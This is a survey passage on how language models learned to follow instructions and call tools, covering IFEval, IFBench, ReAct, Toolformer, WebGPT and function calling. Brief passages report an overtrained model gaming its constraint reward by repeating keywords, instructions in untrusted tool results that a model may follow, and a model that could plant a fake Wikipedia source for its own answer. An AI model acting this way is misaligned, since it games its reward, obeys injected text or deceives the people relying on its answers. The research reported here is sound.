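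Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the result did not just reflect the taste of the people who supplied the data. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it, but the researchers got similar results with prompts written for GPT-3. These preferences show that the small model's responses were more useful to the labellers, but not that the model knew more or could solve harder problems.

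In 78% of comparisons, InstructGPT also beat a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on FLAN's data. Wei and colleagues had found that tuning harmed small models, but it helped an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights. The two results are compatible because the FLAN tests used types of task absent from training, while most of the InstructGPT test prompts resembled the training prompts. There was still some transfer, as InstructGPT could often answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English.

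On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement matters especially for agents, which have to report what a tool returned.

### Instructions that a program can check

Human judgments are slow and expensive, and people disagree about whether a reply is polite enough. Whether it contains a comma is easier to settle. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, IFEval, entirely from instructions that a short program can check. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions. Checks for three of the types could look like this:

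```python
def no_commas(response):
    return "," not in response

def at_least_words(response, n):
    return len(response.split()) >= n

def ends_with(response, phrase):
    return response.strip().endswith(phrase)
```

Even simple checks are sometimes wrong. If a model is told to end with "Thank you for your patience." and puts that sentence in bold, the response fails because the asterisks that mark bold text come after the full stop. IFEval therefore reports a loose score as well as a strict one. The loose check tries all eight combinations of three edits (removing asterisks, the first line and the last line), including no edits, and passes the response if any version passes. It can wrongly pass a response that is over its word limit, since removing the first line may bring it under.

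In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions under the strict check, and every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. By 2025, models with only 2 billion weights scored above 80%.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had become good at following IFEval's 25 types of constraint but not constraints in general. Developers often generated training data from the same list. The researchers built a benchmark, IFBench, with 58 other constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 real user requests. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Some of the new constraints are harder than IFEval's, so overfitting is not the only reason for the lower scores.

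Scores have since risen. The research institute Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, reported in May that Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, while GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. In June, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. By November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page had risen only slightly, to 83.3% for Grok 4.3.

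These scores are a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index in May despite its low IFBench score. The test is also narrow. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of the 300 prompts contain only one constraint. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench's constraints always apply to the whole response, whereas rules in a refund policy depend on the situation and cover what the assistant does as well as how its text looks.

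### Checks as a training signal

A program that checks a response can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, with no labellers or reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints for training, separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and earned reward for each constraint it satisfied. The researchers then varied the training data and found that:

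- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- A model did worse on a familiar constraint when the numbers in it were new, for instance when it had trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test set limits below 20. Training on a range that included and went beyond the test range worked at least as well as training on the same range.
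- Leaving out all constraints on length or keywords during training lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out those on letter case barely mattered.

They also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Both methods used the same prompts and checks. Reinforcement learning scored ten points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), so most of its advantage in this comparison was on familiar constraints.

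Rewarding only the constraints had a cost. One prompt asked for the best price at a flower shop and also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted sections. An overtrained model ignored the maths and just repeated the keywords in bold. Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward model that judges the response as a whole. If a response satisfies at least some constraints, and so has a constraint reward $V$ above zero, its final reward is

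$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if the reward model's score is above a threshold} \\ V - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows the effect on TÜLU 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
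| Reward from constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks combined with a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward preserved most of the general quality but gave up about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) got broader transfer by rewarding more kinds of instruction. Its training set has 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of these constraints concern things like style, which code cannot check. Code checks length, format and keywords, while a second language model reasons about whether the response meets the other constraints. The reward is the average of the two results.

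This training raised an earlier version of TÜLU 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. Scores improved in most of IFEval's categories, including some types of constraint that were absent from the training data. These types are fairly similar to the trained ones, so the other tests are better evidence of transfer. All the training prompts were single requests in English, yet the model followed 54.7% of system-prompt instructions, up from 33.2%, and its score on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. When Peng and colleagues rewarded only the constraints that code can check, its IFEval score fell to 74.7%, so the second model's judgments helped even on a test where code can check every instruction.

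The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Pyatkin and colleagues' training also raised scores on constraints the model had never seen, but they stayed far below its scores on familiar ones. *STAIF* (2026) likewise reports gains on most IFBench constraint types after training on quite different constraints. Models trained to follow one kind of instruction also get better at following others, though not as much, and more varied training helps.

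### Reasoning training and obedience

From late 2024, developers also trained models to write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that a model produces before it answers. This greatly improved results in mathematics. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training also made models worse at following instructions. They added one to three checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, to 420 maths problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

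Low scores alone do not show that reasoning training was to blame, so Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves. They started from base models and used only maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training on maths | All constraints satisfied | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
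| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |

Maths performance improved, but instruction-following roughly halved in the worst case. The evidence is weaker for the three other base models, which satisfied all constraints only about 10% of the time to begin with. Their scores changed by at most about two percentage points, or about nine of the 420 problems.

Fu and colleagues suspected that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits their explanation, but repeating an instruction anywhere also makes it more prominent. Limiting the length of responses during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a small reasoning model followed the constraints slightly better than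 before training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it followed them slightly worse than before training but did much better in maths than with the shorter limit.

Other results from 2025 show drops of different sizes. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason first, with Llama3-8B-Instruct falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning for reasoning lowered another small model's IFEval score only from 62.4% to 59.8%.

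Reasoning models can still be trained to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues never rewarded their models for following the constraints, and other researchers who did so got different results. Peng and colleagues' training raised the IFEval score of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights from 59.9% to 75.6%. On maths, the model gained three points on one test and lost about one on a harder test. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering, and it scored 53.7% on IFBench. The already post-trained version scored 45.9% without that step, but the starting points differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports improvements on five instruction-following benchmarks after training a reasoning model to reason about complex instructions. Grok 4.20 had the top IFBench score in May 2026, running in reasoning mode.

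Instructions can also apply to a model's reasoning trace, for instance to reason in a certain language or within a certain length. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of its traces, and that compliance fell on harder tasks. An operator who tells such a model to leave certain matters out of its reasoning can't count on it to comply, even if its final answer follows every rule.

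Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training in coding and tool use. Some developers now train it separately. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has a reinforcement learning stage for instruction following after the coding stage, with 14,000 prompts whose constraints Python programs can check. Some of the training data also includes a system prompt that the model must keep following when the user challenges it.

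## The first models that searched, calculated and acted (2021 to early 2023)

InstructGPT could follow instructions, but it had no tools. Between late 2021 and early 2023, researchers tried three ways of giving models tools. They trained a model on records of people using a browser, wrote a few examples of tool use into a prompt, and had a model insert tool calls into its own training text.

### WebGPT

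Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by browsing the web. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, built a browser that consists entirely of text. At each step the model read a summary of the situation, including the question, the visible part of the current page and its own past actions, and then wrote one command. The main commands were:

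| Command | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| Search | Sent a query to the Bing search engine |
| Clicked on link | Opened the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Jumped to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saved a passage from the page as a reference |
| End: Answer | Stopped browsing so that the model could write its answer |

The browser ignored any other text, but that text still counted toward a limit of 100 actions. Every step began with a fresh context, so the model's only information about earlier pages was in the summary. Once browsing ended, the model received the question and the passages it had quoted, and wrote an answer that cited those passages.

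A base model has not learned the format of these commands, so contractors answered about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the same browser, spending about 15 minutes on each. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' commands. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, as in InstructGPT.

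Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, which needed no further training, the fine-tuned model researched and answered the same question up to 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Picking the best of 64 probably worked better partly because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more pages, and the reward model's choice can take into account what each attempt found.

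People preferred the answers of the largest model, which had 175 billion weights, to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison is weaker evidence because many of the questions had only a few hasty answers, and people could have recognized the model's answers by their style even after the researchers removed the citations.

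In the comparison with demonstrators, the judges checked whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, rather than researching the facts themselves. This is quicker and less subjective, but it also rewards the model for picking sources that look convincing, as Nakano and colleagues warned. On a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the best model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. In one failure, it relied on a poor source and wrote that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

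### Chain-of-thought prompting

WebGPT wrote one command after another with no reasoning in between. A month after its release, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that written reasoning could greatly improve a model's answers. (Jason Wei had also led the work on FLAN.) An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each problem with its answer. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps that lead to the answer:

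```
Problem:  A shop has 12 kettles. It sells 5 and then receives
          2 boxes of 4. How many kettles does it have now?
Solution: The shop had 12 kettles and sold 5, so 7 were left.
          2 boxes of 4 make 8 kettles. 7 + 8 = 15.
          The answer is 15.
```

Given a new problem after such examples, the model writes out its own steps. Each intermediate result becomes part of the context, so the model can use the 7 to work out the 15.

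Eight examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. The version of PaLM with 8 billion weights fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models wrote steps that were fluent but made no sense.

Wei and colleagues then used LaMDA, another Google model, to test why the method works. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems when prompted with ordinary examples and 14.3% when the examples included chains of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so extra tokens alone did not help, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The benefit therefore came from having meaningful steps in the context before the answer.

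The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 46% had almost correct reasoning, with a small mistake such as a miscalculation or a missing step. To fix the miscalculations, they used a separate calculator program to recompute every equation in the finished text. LaMDA did not call the calculator itself. The corrections raised its score to 17.8% on GSM8K and from 57.9% to 69.3% on MAWPS, a collection of easier problems. PaLM, which was better at arithmetic, gained less than two points on GSM8K.

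### ReAct

When a model reasons without tools, one invented fact can make every later step wrong. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning with actions.

In their notation, an agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t$, which contains everything it has seen and done so far, and chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, such as the commands of a search tool. ReAct enlarges the set to

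$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible text. An element $\hat{a}_t$ of $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It has no effect outside the model and brings back no result, but it joins the context for the next step:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The researchers did not train PaLM for this. They put a few solved tasks in the prompt, with thoughts that people had written. For questions about facts, PaLM had three commands. Search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or a list of similar titles if no article had that exact name. Lookup returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and Finish submitted the answer. This is one of the examples from the prompt, shortened and reworded:

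```
Question:      Who is the Simpsons character Milhouse named after?

Thought 1:     I need to search for Milhouse.
Action 1:      Search[Milhouse]
Observation 1: Milhouse is a recurring character in The Simpsons.

Thought 2:     That leaves out the name. I can look for "named after".
Action 2:      Lookup[named after]
Observation 2: Milhouse was named after President Richard Nixon,
               whose middle name was Milhous.

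Thought 3:     So the answer is Richard Nixon.
Action 3:      Finish[Richard Nixon]
```

On a new question, the model writes the thoughts and actions, and a program supplies the observations. The first result did not contain the answer, so the model uses the second thought to make a new plan. The method is meant to allow this kind of adjustment.

Yao and colleagues used two tests of factual knowledge. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. In the table, "majority vote" means that PaLM wrote 21 separate chains of thought and the most common answer was used.

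| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then majority vote | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Adding thoughts to actions gained about two points on each test. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than reasoning without tools, and even worse than answering directly. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately made its search tool weaker than a real search engine. The best results came from combining ReAct with majority voting. In one combination, PaLM switched to the majority vote if ReAct had not finished within a set number of steps. In the other, it switched to ReAct if the most common answer got less than half the votes, a sign that the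 model was unsure. Systems trained specifically for these tests still did far better, scoring 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

To find out why ReAct lost to plain reasoning on HotpotQA, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method. The incorrect ones divided as follows:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
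| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Answer correct but worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

Even among correct answers, 14% of the chains of thought contained invented facts, compared with 6% for ReAct. Access to Wikipedia nearly eliminated invention, but ReAct more often reasoned badly or got stuck. A typical failure was to keep repeating the same thought and action. The samples are small, and more than a quarter of the supposed errors were correct answers, but the difference in invented facts is too large to be due to chance.

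ReAct's advantage was larger on tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the agent has to do things like find a pepper shaker and put it in a drawer. The researchers tried six prompts on 134 games. ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best prompt, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. Without thoughts, PaLM completed at most 45%, because it lost track of what it had already done or failed to break the goal into parts. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37% in its best trial. ReAct therefore led BUTLER by 34 points with its best prompt, which is the lead the paper headlines, and by 20 points on average across the six prompts.

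WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and must find and buy a suitable product. ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests. PaLM succeeded in 30.1% when it acted without writing thoughts first, about the same as an agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations. Human experts reached 59.6%, mainly because they looked at more products and rephrased their searches more often.

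*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the interleaved thoughts explain such results. It attributes the ALFWorld scores to how closely the solved examples resembled the test task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can hurt performance. The original set-up gives this some support, since each prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the test game. But similarity can't explain why ReAct beat the version without thoughts with all six prompts, because both versions used the same solved games. The thoughts also influenced the agent's actions in one failed game, where the agent succeeded after a person deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to another. The criticism is stronger against the broader claim that ReAct prompting gives a model a general ability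 to plan.

The same prompts gave mixed results with other models. In figures published with their code, Yao and colleagues report that a later version of GPT-3 completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, more than PaLM, but scored 54% on FEVER and 35.8% on WebShop, less than PaLM. Smaller models struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a prompt. For PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights, ReAct was the worst of the four main methods on HotpotQA. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer, ReAct became the best method, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-weight model.

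### TALM

Demonstrations and example thoughts both take human work. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, had already found a way to need fewer of them. They started from a small set of examples of tool use, 150 of them for a test of factual questions, and improved a model in rounds:

1. Fine-tune the model on the current set of examples.
2. Have it attempt many tasks with known answers. For each task, it writes up to 600 different tool calls, a program executes them, and the model writes an answer from each result.
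3. Add every attempt with a correct answer to the set, and repeat.

On the factual questions, a model with 220 million weights and a search tool outscored one with 3 billion weights and no tool. This result somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the search index contained only passages that answered questions in the dataset. The method also requires tasks with known answers, and the model could call the tool only once per task.

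### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, removed the need for known answers. Their idea was that a tool call is useful at some point in a text if its result makes the next words easier to predict. Ordinary web text can then serve as training data. Consider the sentence "The shop sold 87 of its 300 kettles, or 29%." With a useful call inserted, it reads:

```
The shop sold 87 of its 300 kettles, or
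[Calculator(87 / 300) → 0.29] 29%.
```

The researchers, most of them at Meta, used GPT-J, a base model about 25 times smaller than GPT-3. They gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system, and a second language model that answers factual questions. GPT-J labelled its own training data in four stages:

1. A prompt with a few examples asks GPT-J to add calls to a text. By default, the method considers up to five positions where GPT-J gives at least a 5% probability to starting a call, and samples up to five calls at each.
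2. A program executes all the calls.
3. A filter discards every call that doesn't help predict the text that follows.
4. The researchers insert the remaining calls and their results into the original texts and fine-tune GPT-J on them.

The filter compares losses. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a call at position $i$, let

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

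be the model's weighted loss on the rest of the text when $z$ stands in front of it. The weights $w_0$ to $w_4$ are $\frac{5}{15}, \frac{4}{15}, \frac{3}{15}, \frac{2}{15}$ and $\frac{1}{15}$, and all later ones are zero, so only the next five tokens count and the nearest count most. With $c$ for the call and $r$ for its result, the filter computes

$$L_i^+ = L_i(c, r) \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\; L_i(c \text{ without } r)\big)$$

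and keeps the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.5 for the calculator and the translation system and 1.0 for the other tools. The filter uses the minimum because a call can help the model predict the text even without its result. A question such as "Which US president…?" already makes a president's name more likely, and the filter should count only the improvement that comes from the result.

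In the kettle sentence, suppose that the call comes directly before "29" and changes the probability of that token only. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation is:

| Text in front of the sentence | Probability of "29" | Weighted loss on "29" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $\frac{5}{15} \times 3.91 = 1.30$ |
| The call without its result | 3% | $\frac{5}{15} \times 3.51 = 1.17$ |
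| The call and its result | 90% | $\frac{5}{15} \times 0.11 = 0.04$ |

The loss on the other tokens is the same in all three cases and cancels out. The difference is 1.17 − 0.04 = 1.13, which is above 0.5, so the filter keeps the call. If the call came four tokens earlier, "29" would have a weight of only $\frac{1}{15}$, the difference would fall to 0.23, and the filter would discard the call. The model therefore learns to call a tool just before it needs the result.

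Real scores mostly match common sense. A question about the length of the Nile, inserted just before the text gives that length, scored 2.08, while a pointless division of 85 patients by 23 percent scored −0.02. But a useless search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, scored 0.92 and narrowly missed the threshold. The method also needs a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

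After fine-tuning, the model writes text as usual until it produces the arrow that follows a call. A program then stops it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. Schick and colleagues tested it without any examples in the prompt. The first three columns are maths word problems and the last three are factual questions:

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS | Web Questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
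|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 18.5% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Toolformer, calls blocked | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 12.6% | 46.7% |
| Toolformer | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% | 26.3% | 17.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% | 29.0% | 22.6% | 65.9% |

Toolformer scored more than twice as high as GPT-3 on the maths problems, and it used the calculator for 97.9% of them. On the factual questions, it scored higher than GPT-J but lower than GPT-3. The researchers had switched off its question-answering tool for these tests, so it relied on Wikipedia search, which often returned irrelevant passages.

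Toolformer's lead over GPT-3 in maths is less impressive than it seems, because the GPT-3 tested was the original base model with no examples in its prompt. When Wei and colleagues gave a later, instruction-tuned GPT-3 a few solved examples, it scored 70.3%, 65.7% and 72.7% on the same three benchmarks, without reasoning or a calculator. The two teams scored answers slightly differently, but that can hardly explain gaps of more than 50 points. The fairest comparison is between the two Toolformer rows, which differ only in whether the model could call tools.

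The results are also weak evidence that the model had learned when a tool is needed. The researchers made it start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, and it called a tool for every question in the Web Questions set. When the marker had to be the single most likely token, the model called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 26.3% to 19.3%.

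### What the early systems could not do

Each system worked only with the tools that its developers had prepared. Adding the shop's refund_order tool to WebGPT would have required new demonstrations, and adding it to Toolformer would have meant repeating the sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. ReAct needed only new examples in the prompt, but Yao and colleagues noted that tasks with many possible actions can require more examples than fit in the context window. Developers had not yet trained models to use whatever tools a user declares at run time.

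Toolformer also could not chain calls. To say which club a footballer plays for now, it would have needed to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to the second model. The researchers allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools forever. Lifting the limit would not have been enough, because they had sampled the calls for each tool separately, so no training text contained a call that used another call's result. Unlike WebGPT and ReAct, Toolformer also could not rephrase a failed search.

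In ReAct, a call was just a line of text, and the surrounding program had to recognise it. Datasette's *python react pattern*, a small program in this style, finds calls with one line of pattern matching:

```python
action_re = re.compile('^Action: (\w+): (.*)$')
```

The pattern accepts "Action: wikipedia: Django", but nothing in the method forces the model to keep to that format. The pattern misses the call if the model puts a space before "Action" or writes it in lower case, and it cuts off an argument after the first line. If the model starts a line with "Action:" just to give an example of a call, the program will run it.

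Finally, almost all of these tools only retrieved or computed something. *Augmented Language Models*, a survey from February 2023 by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, still listed acting as a step beyond using tools. WebShop's purchases were simulated, and WebGPT could send search queries and follow links but could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it.

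### What survives in current agents

ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation is still a standard way to describe agents. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) presents it as a pattern for building autonomous agents with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) repeats ReAct's description of each thought as extending the context. The tool loop in the refund example follows the same cycle. Hand-written thoughts are no longer necessary because developers now train models to reason before and between tool calls.

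That loop also still runs tools the way Toolformer did. The basic recipe for teaching tool use is still WebGPT's, which trains a model on demonstrations and then against a score. Models also still learn from their own successful attempts at tasks, as they did in TALM and in ReAct's fine-tuning. Parisi and colleagues described TALM's method as a simple case of reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct answer. That kind of reward suits agents better than Toolformer's filter, which keeps tool calls that make the following text easier to predict. A refund is useful because it returns the customer's money, even if it doesn't help predict the next sentence.

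## Function calling becomes a trained interface (from June 2023)

A program that ran ReAct relied on the model to keep to a format it had seen in only a few examples. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to which developers could describe functions in JSON Schema. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned these models to detect when a request needed a function and to respond with JSON that matched the function's description. For example, a request to email a friend about coffee would become a call to send_email with a recipient and a text.

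Developers could also tell the model to call a particular function, which made the feature useful even when there was nothing to execute. To get the names and birthdays of the people in an article, a developer could declare a function that takes them as arguments, then keep the arguments the model supplied.

The loop around the model already existed. Willison's blog note from the same day, *OpenAI*, described the feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct. But developers could now add a tool such as `refund_order` just by declaring it, with no new training or examples.

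OpenAI warned that text returned by an untrusted tool can contain instructions, and that the model may follow them. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Rule 4 of the shop's refund policy requires this kind of confirmation.

### From schema to tokens

Developers work with lists of messages and JSON objects, but the model reads and writes a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule that converts one into the other. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from Moonshot AI, describes such a template in detail.

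Each message in Kimi K2's template consists of a marker, the kind of message, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The markers are special tokens with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. Software normally converts a customer's text into ordinary tokens only, so typing the same characters does not produce a marker. This avoids a weakness of the ReAct parser, which could treat an example of a call as a real one.

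The tool declarations form one message. Kimi K2's developers usually write them in TypeScript, a programming language with a compact notation for types. The declaration of refund_order would look roughly like this:

```typescript
// Pays back the listed items. Cannot be reversed.
type refund_order = (_: {
  order_id: string,
  item_ids: string[],
  pay_to: "original_payment" | "gift_card"
}) => any;
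```

The TypeScript version contains the same constraints as the JSON schema in the shop example but takes up less of the context window. For two simple tools in the report, the JSON version has 39 lines and the TypeScript version has 14. Part of the training data still uses JSON so that the model also works with other companies' software.

After the declarations and the customer's message, the model begins to write. If it decides to look up the order, its output consists of these pieces:

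| Piece of the output | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening of the section for calls | One special token |
| Opening of a call | One special token |
| Identifier of the call | `functions.get_order:0` |
| Opening of the arguments | One special token |
| Arguments | `{"order_id": "#W1042"}` |
| End of the call | One special token |
| End of the section | One special token |

The model predicts the special tokens like any other token, so deciding to call a tool means giving a high probability to the token that opens the tool-call section. A parser then finds the special tokens, reads the tool's name and arguments between them, and passes these to the harness as an object. The model can still write malformed JSON, so Kimi K2's developers added a module that restricts which tokens it can choose inside a call.

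The harness returns the order record in a message of the tool kind, together with the call's identifier.

### Several calls at once

Suppose the customer asks about two orders. Kimi K2 can put both lookups in the same section, as `functions.get_order:0` and `functions.get_order:1`. The harness may run them at the same time, and either result may come back first. The identifiers show which result belongs to which order, which the tool name can't do because both calls use `get_order`. The number at the end of each identifier counts all calls in the conversation, so if the next call were a refund, it would be `functions.refund_order:2`.

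Parallel calls save time because the model writes them all in one run instead of running once for each. But it has to write them before it sees any result, so they suit only independent steps. The assistant can look up two orders in parallel, but it has to look up an order before refunding it, because the refund depends on the delivery date.

### Creating examples from functions

A model can use a tool it has never seen only if it has learned to read tool declarations in general, which takes training on many different tools. Few people write down requests together with the exact calls that fulfil them, so researchers start with a function and have a language model write a request that needs it. That way, they already know which function is the right one for the request.

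In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for 1,645 APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), each of which loads a machine-learning model from a public collection. GPT-4 read each API's documentation and wrote ten requests for it. The researchers told it not to mention the API's name or give other hints, because a request that names the function would teach the trained model only to copy. They wrote just 18 examples by hand. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open model.

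Without documentation in the prompt, the resulting model, Gorilla, chose the right API for 59.1% of requests about Torch Hub, one of the collections, compared with 38.7% for GPT-4. It named a nonexistent API in 7.0% of cases, compared with 36.6% for GPT-4. However, Patil and colleagues split their data by request rather than by API, so Gorilla had probably trained on other requests for most of the APIs in the test. The result shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a fixed set of tools, but not that the model can use new ones.

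Another version was trained with documentation in the prompt, so that it would learn to read the documentation instead of recalling it. That version needs a good search system to supply the right page. When the model trained without documentation was given search results, wrong pages caused errors, and its accuracy fell by 21.5% on Torch Hub and 47.6% on another collection.

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested the use of new tools directly. It collected 53,190 APIs from an online marketplace, for purposes such as checking the weather or sports results, and kept the 16,464 that worked reliably. ChatGPT received a few of these APIs at a time and wrote nearly 200,000 requests for them, many of which needed several tools. Tools to be combined came from the same category or collection, because randomly chosen tools rarely have a common use.

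ChatGPT then tried to fulfil the requests with real calls. A single ReAct run often failed because one mistake could trap the model in a loop, so Qin and colleagues let it search a tree of possible actions. When a path looked hopeless, ChatGPT could call a function to abandon it, return to an earlier step and try something different. On a test set, this raised the share of completed requests from 35.3% to 63.8%. Running ReAct repeatedly with the same total resources reached only 44.5%. The researchers kept the 126,486 successful solutions and used them to fine-tune a version of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion weights.

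The table shows how often this model, ToolLLaMA, completed requests that needed a single tool. All three models used the tree search and received the documentation for the relevant APIs.

| Model | New requests, tools from training | New tools, category from training | New tools, new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 57.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
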